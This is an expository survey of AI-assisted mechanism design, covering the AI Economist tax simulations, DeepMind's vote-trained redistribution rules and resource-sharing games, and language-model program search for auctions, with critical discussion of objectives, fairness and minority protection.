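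A designer might set *G* to zero for the very rich, so that an extra dollar for them counts for nothing. If α is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the formula gives a top rate of 73%, the figure Peter Diamond and Saez published in 2011. If *e* is 0.5, the rate falls to 57%, so economists can agree on the formula and still disagree widely about the tax. A critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that credible changes to the inputs more easily show that top American rates are already too high. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva reached 83% by also accounting for top earners who bargain for higher pay, according to Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners*.

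### A tax on height

In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2010) concluded from standard theory that a utilitarian government should take height into account when setting taxes, a recommendation they expected many readers to find absurd. Tall people earn more on average. One study they cite found that each extra inch is associated with 1.8% higher wages among white American men. Height therefore provides some information about productivity, and people can't change it to avoid tax.

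In the model, letting the tax depend on height usually helps the government and never hurts it, because it could still choose the old schedule. If the tax ignores height, the government has to make sure that no worker would gain by earning what any other worker earns, whatever their heights. Once the tax depends on height, a tall worker can no longer claim the treatment meant for a short one, so the government has fewer incentive constraints to satisfy.

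The best policy moves money between height groups until it costs the same, on average, to raise wellbeing in each. If the value of money is logarithmic, average spending is equal across the groups, so the tax cancels the whole average advantage of being tall. Mankiw and Weinzierl applied the model to 1,738 white American men in their thirties and calculated that a tall man earning $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more in tax than a short man with the same income.

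One reply is to accept the height tax. Governments already adjust tax bills for traits other than income, such as number of children, and a height tax may seem absurd only because it is unfamiliar. But the argument applies to any trait that people can't change and that predicts productivity. Mankiw and Weinzierl observe that including women would probably make a height tax more valuable, because it would partly act as a tax on being male.

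Another reply is to abandon the objective, as someone who thinks tall people are entitled to their earnings would do. Mankiw and Weinzierl explain that a height tax follows from a broad class of objectives that depend only on individual wellbeing, so changing the welfare weights would not meet this person's objection. Some economists, including Mankiw, have explored taxes that match the benefits each person receives from the government.

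A designer can also keep the objective and add a norm of equal treatment, so that two people with the same income pay the same tax whatever their height. This norm is easy to write down, and the government in Mankiw and Weinzierl's comparison case, which ignores height, already obeys it. The designer has to accept a lower score and specify which traits the norm covers, because a strict version would rule out tax relief for children.

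The third reply seems the most practical for an automated designer because it turns a vague objection into a constraint that a program can satisfy. The AI Economist had such a constraint, since its planner had to offer every worker the same tax schedule and couldn't observe their skills.

### A world of wood, stone and houses

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) put four workers on a 25-by-25 grid. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on the worker's skill. Each game lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

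Every worker is a neural network that learns to maximise

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

where *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is the labour spent so far, and η is 0.23, which makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the last. Building a house uses 2.1 units of labour. For the most skilled worker, with 1,000 coins already, the payment for one more house is worth about 4.5 units without tax. At a marginal rate of 50%, it is worth about 2.8, including the worker's share of the redistributed tax, so building still pays. At 80%, it is worth only 1.8, and the worker is better off stopping.

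The planner is another neural network. At the start of each tax year, it sets a rate between 0% and 100% for each of seven income brackets. The brackets match the American ones, with one coin standing for $1,000. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner can observe the workers' incomes, possessions, trades and positions on the map, but not their skill or labour.

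The workers and the planner learn at the same time. As the workers adapt to the taxes, the best taxes change, and when the planner adjusts them, it disrupts what the workers have learned. Early in training, inexperienced workers could learn from random high rates that working is never worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the workers without taxes. They then raised the highest permitted rate gradually from 10% to 100%, and rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its choices so that it would explore.

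Unlike the earlier linear programs and auction networks, the AI Economist has no truthfulness constraint, because its workers don't report anything. It relies on simulated workers to find their best response to each tax schedule, so its results apply to people only to the extent that those workers behave as people would.

The workers behaved plausibly in some respects. Nobody assigned them jobs, but the less skilled learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses.

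### What equality times productivity rewards

Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one number to maximise, equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is

1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)

where *N* is the number of workers and the Gini index is the sum of the differences between every worker's coins and every other's, counting each pair twice, divided by 2*N* times the total. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

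Very different societies can get the same score:

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Richest | Productivity | Equality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Society B | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.286 | 400 |
| Society C | 50 | 100 | 250 | 250 | 650 | 0.615 | 400 |

Society B is three and a half times as rich as Society A, but its poorest member has half as much as Society A's. Some people would much prefer one to the other, yet the planner's score is the same for both. Society C is Society B with 750 of the richest worker's coins destroyed, and it also gets the same score.

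This is not a coincidence of the numbers. With four workers, the formula simplifies to

2a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the coins of the poorest, second-poorest and third-poorest workers. Zheng and colleagues don't write it this way, but it follows from their definitions. The richest worker's coins don't appear at all. Leaving one more coin with that worker adds nothing to the score, while taking it and dividing it equally adds 1. The planner's only reason to let the richest worker keep more than the others is that heavier taxes would discourage work and leave less to share.

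The score also does not depend on labour or history. It would not change if the most skilled builder and the laziest worker swapped all their coins at the end of the game. Nozick's objection to judging a distribution only by how much each person holds applies almost exactly to this objective.

### Results in the simulated economies

In the 2020 experiments, the AI Economist scored 16% higher than the best alternative, a schedule based on Saez's formula. The American federal schedule for 2018 was also among the alternatives. Under the AI Economist, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower than in an economy without taxes.

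The journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) added economies with ten workers, other maps, and a second objective. The paper calls this objective utilitarian, although it gives more weight to workers with lower pre-tax incomes. Unlike equality times productivity, it counts labour against workers' welfare.

| Experiment | Workers | Objective | Improvement over Saez's formula |
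|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality times productivity | 16% |
| 2022, open map | 4 | Equality times productivity | 12% |
| 2022, open map | 10 | Equality times productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022, open map | 4 | Weighted wellbeing | 8% |
| 2022, open map | 10 | Weighted wellbeing | 2% |

The researchers also tested the AI Economist on a problem with a known theoretical answer, a simpler economy in which each worker makes one decision that doesn't affect anyone else. It found nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula. This is good evidence that the learning method works, as was RegretNet's recovery of known auctions.

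In the larger economy, Saez's formula fails because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled worker pays it. But that worker then buys less wood and stone, so prices fall and the gatherers earn less.

Zheng and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the workers' incomes and tax rates, but the formula worked best with one of around 3. For a top bracket with α at 1.5 and *G* at zero, the higher elasticity would lower the rate from 43% to 18%. It partly makes up for the missing trade effects, but it no longer describes how any individual worker responds.

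In 2022 the researchers made the comparison fairer by giving Saez's formula whichever elasticity worked best for each objective. The comparison still favours the AI Economist on equality times productivity, because Saez's formula doesn't maximise that product. The ordinary American schedule often beat the formula on this measure, especially with ten workers, and on one map the AI Economist's lead over the American schedule was not statistically significant.

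The planner's tax schedules also depended on the map. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, but the schedules varied much more between settings. On a map divided by water, for example, the rates depended on whether the two most skilled workers lived in the half with more resources. Zheng and colleagues consider this evidence that the method adapts well. They also write that the economies are too complex for anyone to explain the schedules intuitively. With Saez's formula, by contrast, a critic can trace a disputed rate to the elasticity, the income distribution or the welfare weights.

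### Workers who shift their income between years

The simulated workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next, instead of a steady amount. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from tax evasion, which their simulation makes impossible.

Shifting income from one year to another can lower a worker's total tax when marginal rates fall as income rises. If the rate is 70% on the first 100 coins and 20% on the rest, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 140 in total, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 90. If the rates are swapped, the first worker pays 40 and the second still pays 90, so shifting income raises the tax. The workers did not shift income under the American schedule, where marginal rates rise with income.

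This income shifting is gaming by the participants. The planner was trained alongside workers who did it, so its schedule accounted for the shifting and still got the highest score. That is an advantage over theories that treat each tax year separately. But the schedule can account only for tricks that the simulated workers can learn, and these workers can't move abroad, take their pay as shares or hire an accountant.

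### What the objective left out

The planner could choose rates that few governments would consider. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues report in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that the AI Economist set marginal rates above 50% at every level of income and up to 80% on lower incomes. They call this schedule regressive and doubt that it would be politically palatable. One of them, David Parkes, also worked on the AI Economist.

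In 2022, however, Zheng and colleagues described their main four-worker schedule as neither progressive nor regressive, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates in the neighbouring brackets. Since different settings produced such different schedules, the description by Tacchetti and colleagues may fit only some of them.

High rates on low incomes don't necessarily leave poor workers worse off. Everyone who earns more than 100 coins also pays the tax on their first 100, so these rates raise a lot of money from the most skilled worker without reducing what that worker keeps from building another house. The simulation then shares the money equally among the workers. In the four-worker economy, the most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others than under the alternative schedules. The less skilled workers received more than they paid, but kept little of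 what they earned in the heavily taxed brackets.

The neural network is only part of the explanation for these schedules. Saez's formula also produced mostly falling rates in the 2020 economy, and economists working by hand have recommended top rates of 73% and 83%. An objective that gives no value to the richest worker's coins was always likely to lead to heavy taxes.

The specification also omits at least two norms that many taxpayers hold. One is that rates should not fall as income rises. The other is that people may keep a reasonable share of what they earn, however useful the money would be elsewhere. Both would be easy to add as constraints on the seven rates. The training program already capped the rates at 10% and then raised the cap to 100%, to help the workers learn. A designer who believed that nobody should pay more than half of an extra coin in tax could have stopped raising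 the cap at 50%.

A participation constraint would require a fallback, such as what each worker could earn without the government, so a cap would not be enough. That fallback is hard to define when earnings depend on trade, public order and other people's work. Even so, the planner's specification set no minimum for what a worker could end up with.

### A test with human players

The 2020 study also tested the taxes on people. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had them play in groups of four. Each session had four five-minute games, each under a different tax system, in random order. Players received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their coins and labour, and earned $11.26 on average.

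The researchers chose one learned schedule, which they named "Camelback" after its shape, and kept its rates fixed. Human players earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the bracket limits by three. They had no trading interface that players found usable, so they removed trade from the game.

On equality times productivity, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and American schedules, and its advantage was statistically significant only against the game without taxes. On a measure that gives more weight to the wellbeing of poorer players, it did significantly better than all three. The published results for the two measures come from different batches of players.

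Even these modest results warrant caution. In the first batch, the statistical test treated each player as a separate observation, although the four players in a game all share one score for equality times productivity. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins. This rule was meant to exclude players who had disconnected or stopped moving, but if a tax discouraged people so much that they gave up, it would have removed the evidence.

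In the simulation, part of the AI Economist's advantage came from keeping the skilled builder buying materials from the gatherers. The experiment with human players also removed trade, so it could not test whether this would work with people.

People also behaved in ways the simulated workers had not. Some built houses to block others from the wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of trade was partly responsible, since a player who can't sell to a neighbour has less reason to leave them alone. A planner trained only on the simulated workers would not have learned to guard against this behaviour.

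Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal" and note that they appeared only in the earlier version of the paper. The experiment suggests that a learned schedule can be used with real players without its performance collapsing. It gives little reason to think the schedule is better than Saez's, and it did not measure whether players thought the taxes were fair.

### From simulated taxes to real policy

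Researchers soon applied the same framework to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) combined a model of how the disease spreads with one of how lockdowns cause unemployment. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the simulation reproduced some real patterns, such as strict early measures that governments later relaxed. It also produced a policy predicted to keep deaths low without too large a fall in employment. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and did not endorse its policies for real use.

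When Salesforce announced the journal article on its tax research, it wrote that the experiments gave "a solid indication that AI-designed policies are more effective than traditional economic methods". The evidence supports this claim only within the simulator and for the chosen objectives.

The researchers did not endorse the 2020 tax schedule for any real economy, and in 2022 they wrote that their conclusions were not meant for use in the real world. Their simulated economy was small, its workers' rewards depended only on their own coins and labour, and a single skill number represented everything that affects a person's pay. Researchers building tax planners on language models have since tried to make the simulated people more varied.

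Zheng and colleagues also warned that a model that leaves out part of the workforce could recommend taxes that harm those workers. Richer data could allow a government to set a separate tax for each person, which they thought would need serious public debate. In their ethics statement, they added that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use the AI system's results to hide this. They asked anyone basing policy on such simulations to make the code open to inspection.

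## Redistribution rules trained on people's votes, 2022 to 2025

The AI Economist maximised equality times productivity because its designers had picked that formula. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to leave the choice to the people who would live under the rules. They trained a neural network to divide money among the players of a small game, and scored it by how many players would vote for its rule. The network still has an objective, the number of votes, but the researchers no longer have to decide how much lost output a gain in equality is worth.

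### One rich player and three others

Four people play ten rounds. In every round one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins. The other three receive the same amount as each other, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The computer picks the head player at random. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the four.

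Koster and colleagues began with three rules that correspond to well-known views about fairness:

- **Strict egalitarian.** Everyone gets a quarter of the fund.
- **Libertarian.** Everyone gets back 1.6 times their own contribution.
- **Liberal egalitarian.** Everyone's share depends on the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as one who gives 10 out of 10. The idea is that people should answer for their choices but not for the luck they started with.

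In a first experiment with 756 people, each of these rules had a drawback. Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back from it, so each player earns more by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others contribute. Contributions fell from round to round. They rose under the libertarian rule, which removes this incentive but leaves the head player much richer than the rest. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the head player did not.

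### Training a rule to win votes

Training a network directly on people would have taken too many games. The researchers instead used about 4,800 pilot games to train other neural networks to imitate human players by predicting how many coins a person would contribute next. These simulated players then played as many games as the training needed.

The simulated players also voted. Each preferred rule A to rule B with probability

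1/(1 + e^(−1.4(x_A − x_B)))

where *x* is the player's total payout from the fund under that rule, divided by the player's endowment. Koster and colleagues chose this measure because it had best predicted people's votes in the pilot games. It has a side effect. One more coin raises *x* by 0.25 for a player who receives 4 coins a round, but by only 0.1 for a player who receives 10. When both players are equally undecided, a coin therefore buys about two and a half times as much support from the poorer one. The formula is meant to describe voters, but it influences the result much as welfare weights influence an optimal tax.

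The network that designed the rule took the four players' endowments and contributions for the current round as input and returned each player's share of the fund. The researchers used reinforcement learning to maximise the expected number of votes its rule would get from the four players in a contest with the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the three rules and mixtures of them. They then tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data to the simulation and trained the network again.

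### What the learned rule pays

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it penalizes free riders by returning almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

Suppose the head player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 22 coins to 35.2. The libertarian rule pays the head player 16 and the others 6.4 each. All four have contributed the same fraction of their coins, so the learned rule pays each of them about 8.8. The head player gets about 7.2 fewer coins than under the libertarian rule, and each of the others gets about 2.4 more.

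The next table shows what happens if the head player contributes less while the others still contribute everything. The network has no exact formula, so its figures are based on an approximation, the liberal egalitarian rule with a cut-off at half.

| Head player contributes | Fund after growth | Payout, libertarian | Payout, learned rule | Final coins, libertarian | Final coins, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
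| 10 | 35.2 | 16 | 8.8 | 16 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 6.4 | Almost 0 | 12.4 | About 6 |
| 0 | 19.2 | 0 | Almost 0 | 10 | About 10 |

On these figures, a head player who contributes everything ends the round with less than the 10 coins they started with. By the same calculation, they break even only if the others have at least 5 coins each. If the others have less, a selfish head player would do best to keep everything, which may be why head players did not learn to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule.

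### How people voted

In the main test, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. Nobody told the players how either rule worked. They then voted, and a lottery picked the rule for four more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being picked equaled its share of the votes. Each vote therefore added 25 percentage points to the chance of the rule it supported, so no player could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

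The first three experiments had 4,776 participants. The learned rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule, and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. The preprint by Koster and colleagues breaks the votes down by endowment, and its figures for the liberal egalitarian contest add up to 1,768 votes, which would make the learned rule's share 53.8%.

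| Coins per round | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

The learned rule clearly beat two rivals but only narrowly beat the third, a one-line formula that philosophers had already described. In the most unequal groups it got fewer votes than that formula, although it had narrowly won among simulated players, with 51%. Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions, where the learned rule got 47.4%, and reported no reliable difference. The published version used a one-tailed test, which can detect only a lead for the learned rule.

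The learned rule also beat human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for up to an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the learned rule to the referees' divisions. The referees were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who gave most of what they had.

### Whether a majority may take from a minority

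The three poorer players hold three of the four votes. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules, and the best predictor of their vote was which rule they thought would earn them more. A rule can therefore win the vote by moving money from the head player to the others, as the learned rule did in the example.

That may be legitimate. The head player got 10 coins by luck, and a rule that pays people according to the share of their coins they contribute keeps payouts from depending entirely on that luck. The libertarian rule isn't neutral either, since it multiplies the advantage the computer handed out. No rule in this game can redistribute the coins a player keeps, so every player can keep their full endowment by contributing nothing.

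The same transfer can also look like a majority ignoring a minority's claim. In the example, the head player contributed 10 of the 22 coins and got back fewer than 10, even though the fund had grown by 60%. The other three each got back more than twice what they put in. The fallback offers less protection than it seems, because players had to contribute before they could see how the rule would treat them.

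The first reading is more persuasive when coins are assigned at random. But the objective would be the same if players had earned their coins. The network's inputs include how much each player has but not how they got it, and the simulated voters respond only to payouts. Real voters might treat earned wealth differently, but this experiment could not show whether they would.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from democracy. They consider the problem less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. In DeepMind's announcement of the study, they explain that they made sure the better-endowed players were the minority.

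This is a weak defence of votes as an objective, because it depends on who happened to be in the minority. Suppose three players had 10 coins and one had 2, and everyone contributed everything. The libertarian rule would pay the three rich players 16 each and the poor one 3.2, while the liberal egalitarian rule would pay all four 12.8. If everyone voted for their own payout, the libertarian rule would win by three votes to one, and the same objective would then favour the rule that leaves the poorest player worse off.

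A further experiment suggests that the freedom to withhold coins protected the head player from larger transfers. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players and neglected the head player. In tests with real people, the head player soon stopped contributing, everyone had less to share, and 57.2% of 736 players preferred the original rule. Training a rule to win votes would not give the same protection to a minority that cannot withhold its contribution, such as landowners whose fields a majority wants to divide.

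The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy. In their preprint, they mention hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect specific groups, without arguing for or against them. A useful constraint in this game could be that nobody gets back fewer coins than they put in. A rule can always satisfy this because the fund always grows. In the example, the head player would get at least 10 coins and the others could still have 8.4 each, compared with 6.4 under the libertarian rule.

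The network treats all four seats in the game alike, so it cannot learn a rule such as "never pay player 2". This symmetry doesn't protect the head player, whom the network can recognise by the 10 coins.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name Democratic AI. They describe the method as essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organised groups and deliberation. People may change their minds when they argue with one another, and a program that adds up existing preferences does not allow for this.

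This is partly a dispute about a label. Koster and colleagues say they don't support "AI government" and see the method as a way to find policies for elected representatives to consider. But the point about deliberation also applies to the experiment. Its procedure had no stage where the head player could tell the others that a rule was unfair, or where they could explain why they thought it was fair.

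### Starting without hand-made rules

In Democratic AI, voters judged the rules, but researchers still chose the rival that the network had to beat and the formula for simulated players' votes. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed both. Its network starts with a random rule and competes for votes against copies of itself.

In each cycle, groups of four people play two games under the same rule and vote for the game they preferred. The games differ only in how people happen to play, but the researchers can still learn from the votes which outcomes people like. They use this data to train models of how people contribute and vote. They then improve the rule in simulation and recruit new people to play under it.

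Training stopped producing meaningful gains after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000. It used about a quarter as many games as the earlier training and produced a similar rule, including the penalty for low contributions. The final rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The two training methods were rather different, so the similarity of their rules is some evidence that neither result was an accident.

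The penalty became harsher with training. In one condition, the head player had 10 coins and the others had 8. If the head player contributed nothing and the others gave only 2 coins each, the head player's share of the fund was about 17% after four cycles and 6.1% after seven.

HCMD-zero makes fewer assumptions about what people want, but Balaguer and colleagues point out that it has the same incentive to please the three poorer players. They also list majority dictatorship and strategic voting among its limitations. Real people also have to live under the rules before they are finished. That does little harm in an online game, but for a real tax or benefit the researchers suggest ruling out harmful policies in advance or starting from a rule that has already been through simulation.

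### Sharing a pool that can run out

For a harder game, the DeepMind researchers went back to choosing the objective themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to maximise players' total earnings, without asking for votes.

The game starts with a pool of 200 units. In each round the network allocates some of the pool to four players, who each decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely. A player who keeps more than that benefits at the others' expense.

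The two obvious rules both fail. If everyone gets an equal allocation, players can keep everything and rely on the others to refill the pool. Only 5% of games with this rule lasted all 40 rounds. If allocations are proportional to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, and then has nothing to return. With this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part.

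When players returned too little, the trained network excluded them, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. In a test with 160 groups, 40 for each rule, it produced a total about 150% greater than the proportional rule did, with less inequality. It kept 65% of games going to the end, more than half of those with all four players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) reports a similar tension in simulated networks of players, where equal allocation can weaken the incentive to contribute and proportional allocation can make an early advantage last.

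The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the network. It mixes equal and proportional allocation, and gives equal allocation a weight of

(R/200)²²

where *R* is the number of units in the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, but only 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180, so players share equally only when the pool is almost full.

In the final comparison, with 80 groups for each rule, players clearly preferred this formula to a retrained network. They rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The formula also divided the money more equally, but the network produced a larger total, so a designer who looked only at the total would have picked the network.

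Players may have preferred the formula partly because they read an explanation of how it worked, while players under the network were told only that it was meant to earn everyone as much as possible. That is still a reason to choose the formula, since nobody could have explained the network as clearly.

### Learning from people who respond

In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom built these systems, describe the problems of training rules on human behaviour. If the designer and the participants learn at the same speed, the rule is always fitted to outdated behaviour. One remedy is to let simulated players adapt fully to each version of the rule before the designer changes it. A rule trained this way for the redistribution game also encouraged new groups of people to contribute.

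A harder problem is that designers need data on how people behave under a good rule before they have one. Simulated players are trained on data from people who played under worse rules, so they may be wrong about how people would react to a better one. HCMD-zero deals with this by collecting new data in every cycle. Its results show that this is necessary, because its models of people predicted behaviour less accurately the further the rule moved from the one used to collect their training data.

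Imitation can also miss sudden changes in a whole group. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which many people adopt once enough others have one. A model trained on the early years would not predict the jump in adoption. Modelling people's goals instead of copying their behaviour also has a weakness, because different goals can explain the same choices.

Participants may also behave strategically because they know their data will train the rule. Suppose head players agree to stop contributing whenever their payout falls slightly. The simulation will then model rich players as very sensitive to redistribution, and the network will design a rule that takes less from them. The head players lose some coins during data collection but gain under every later rule. Poorer players could also vote against a rule they like in the hope of getting a better one.

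Ordinary incentive compatibility doesn't rule out this kind of false report. The lottery in the Democratic AI study made honest voting safe for the four rounds that followed, but it didn't address how a vote could affect later training. The players had little reason to exploit this, since they were strangers in random positions and the researchers tried to stop them from coming back. Taxpayers or regular users of a trading platform would have more reason to, because they would be subject to the rule their behaviour had trained. Tacchetti and colleagues write that neither the training process nor the finished rule is guaranteed to resist such manipulation.

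The review's first ethical concern is how researchers decide which people to sample and how to combine their preferences. A simple majority may override legitimate minority views. The review suggests choosing participants more carefully, for instance by a fair random selection of representatives, and using more sophisticated voting rules. It also acknowledges that voting alone is a limited form of democracy, and suggests that language models could help people deliberate.

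Tacchetti and colleagues also argue that a policy gains legitimacy when people can understand it, which is difficult with a large neural network. Partly for this reason, Koster and colleagues gave their 2022 network no memory, so that they could draw its whole rule as a simple chart. They gave the network for the shared pool a memory, although a version without one performed almost as well. The behaviour of the network with memory was hard to explain, so they wrote the simpler formula.

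## Language models that write mechanisms as code, 2025 and 2026

Koster and colleagues wrote their simple formula by hand, after learning from a neural network what worked. Since 2025, other researchers have had language models write the mechanism directly as a short program. People can read such a program line by line, which they can't do with a network's weights. But the search still keeps whichever programs score well, so a flawed score can still produce a flawed mechanism.

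### How program search works

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as used in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. A language model writes programs, and an evaluator, an ordinary program supplied by the user, runs and scores each one. The process starts with a few simple programs. In each round, the model writes variations on some of the better programs, and the evaluator scores the results. The next round starts from the highest scorers.

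Many good solutions can be written as short programs. Language models usually make sensible edits to code, whereas older evolutionary methods made random ones. FunSearch, an earlier system, evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, as can OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on it.

### A blank function and a fixing process

Liu and colleagues used FunSearch to design auctions. They wrote most of the auction code by hand and left one function for the model to write. For a single item, this function takes the bids and decides who wins, if anyone. Hand-written code then calculates the price, and the function's score is the average revenue over 10,000 sampled sets of bids. The search starts from a version of the function that never sells the item.

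Hand-written code, called a "fixing process", turns any function the model writes into a mechanism with the required properties before the evaluator scores it. For a single item, the code raises the winner's price, as Guo and colleagues later did to repair their neural networks. Because the score is based on the repaired auction, a function that needs heavy repair loses revenue and tends to be eliminated.

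The second application needs a more elaborate fix. Four people who each want one item bid for two identical items. Under the standard truthful rule, the two highest bidders win and each pays the third-highest bid. If there is no seller to receive this money, the group wants to refund as much of it as possible. Total refunds must not exceed total payments, and no one's bid may affect their own refund. The blank function therefore calculates each person's refund from the other three people's bids.

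Suppose the model writes a function that ignores the bids and gives everyone 0.5:

| Bidder | Bid | Payment | Function's refund | After an even cut | Final refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

The refunds come to twice the payments, so the fix first cuts each one by 0.25. But Cleo can then gain by lying. If she bids 0.7, the winners pay 0.7 each, there is more money to share, and her refund rises to 0.35. To prevent this, the fix instead reduces each person's refund by the largest cut that any bid by that person could cause. For Cleo this is 0.4, the cut that would apply if she bid 0.2 or less, so her refund is 0.1 whatever she bids.

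Each final refund is half the lowest bid among the other three people, which is exactly the rule that economists and computer scientists had already published for this case. Liu and colleagues don't point this out, but it follows from their formula. The fix can therefore turn a function with no ideas in it into a respectable mechanism, so some of the credit for the results belongs to the people who wrote the fix.

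The search improved on the published rule. With bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winners pay an average total of 0.8, and the published rule returns about 0.5 of it. The best evolved function returned 0.584. When Liu and colleagues instead scored functions on how closely they imitated a trained neural network, the best returned 0.592, while the network itself returned 0.625.

### Rediscovering known auctions

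The framework also recovered Myerson's virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the search started from a function that always returned 0 and reached the correct formula in about 200 rounds. Earlier rounds tried close but incorrect formulas such as v − F(v)/f(v).

Stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote the formula in one or two attempts and, when asked, explained it by citing Myerson's theory. They were evidently remembering it. When Liu and colleagues deleted the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the prompt, GPT-4o had to search too. The researchers acknowledge that memory would help little with an unsolved problem. The prompt also helped the slower search a good deal by supplying *F* and *f* as ready-made functions, limiting the answer to five lines and discouraging arbitrary constants.

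For two bidders with correlated values, the evolved auctions earned 0.3857, the same as an extension of Myerson's auction, and a neural network earned 0.3878. One evolved function sold to the higher bidder whenever that bid was above 0.5. A second-price auction with a reserve of 0.5 allocates the same way, but it scored lower. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fix deriving different prices for the two. But the fix sets prices only from who wins at each set of bids, so identical allocations should lead to identical prices. The difference probably came from ties or rounding in the evaluator, in which case the extra score did not reflect a better auction.

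### What readable code adds

The auction fix guarantees only that bidding is truthful, that nobody pays more than they bid, and that the item has a single winner. It would accept a function that favoured the first bidder in every close contest. It would also accept one that sold Ada's car without asking her, because the fallback is still zero. A reader of the code might notice the favouritism but would be less likely to notice the missing owner, since ownership doesn't appear in the code.

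*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers no fix, but it shows how reading the code can help. In the study, a model wrote rules for placing facilities such as clinics along a line. People report where they want a facility and may lie to pull the nearest one closer. The evaluator tries ten random lies per person in each of 1,000 sampled cases and adds a large penalty if the average gain from lying exceeds a small tolerance.

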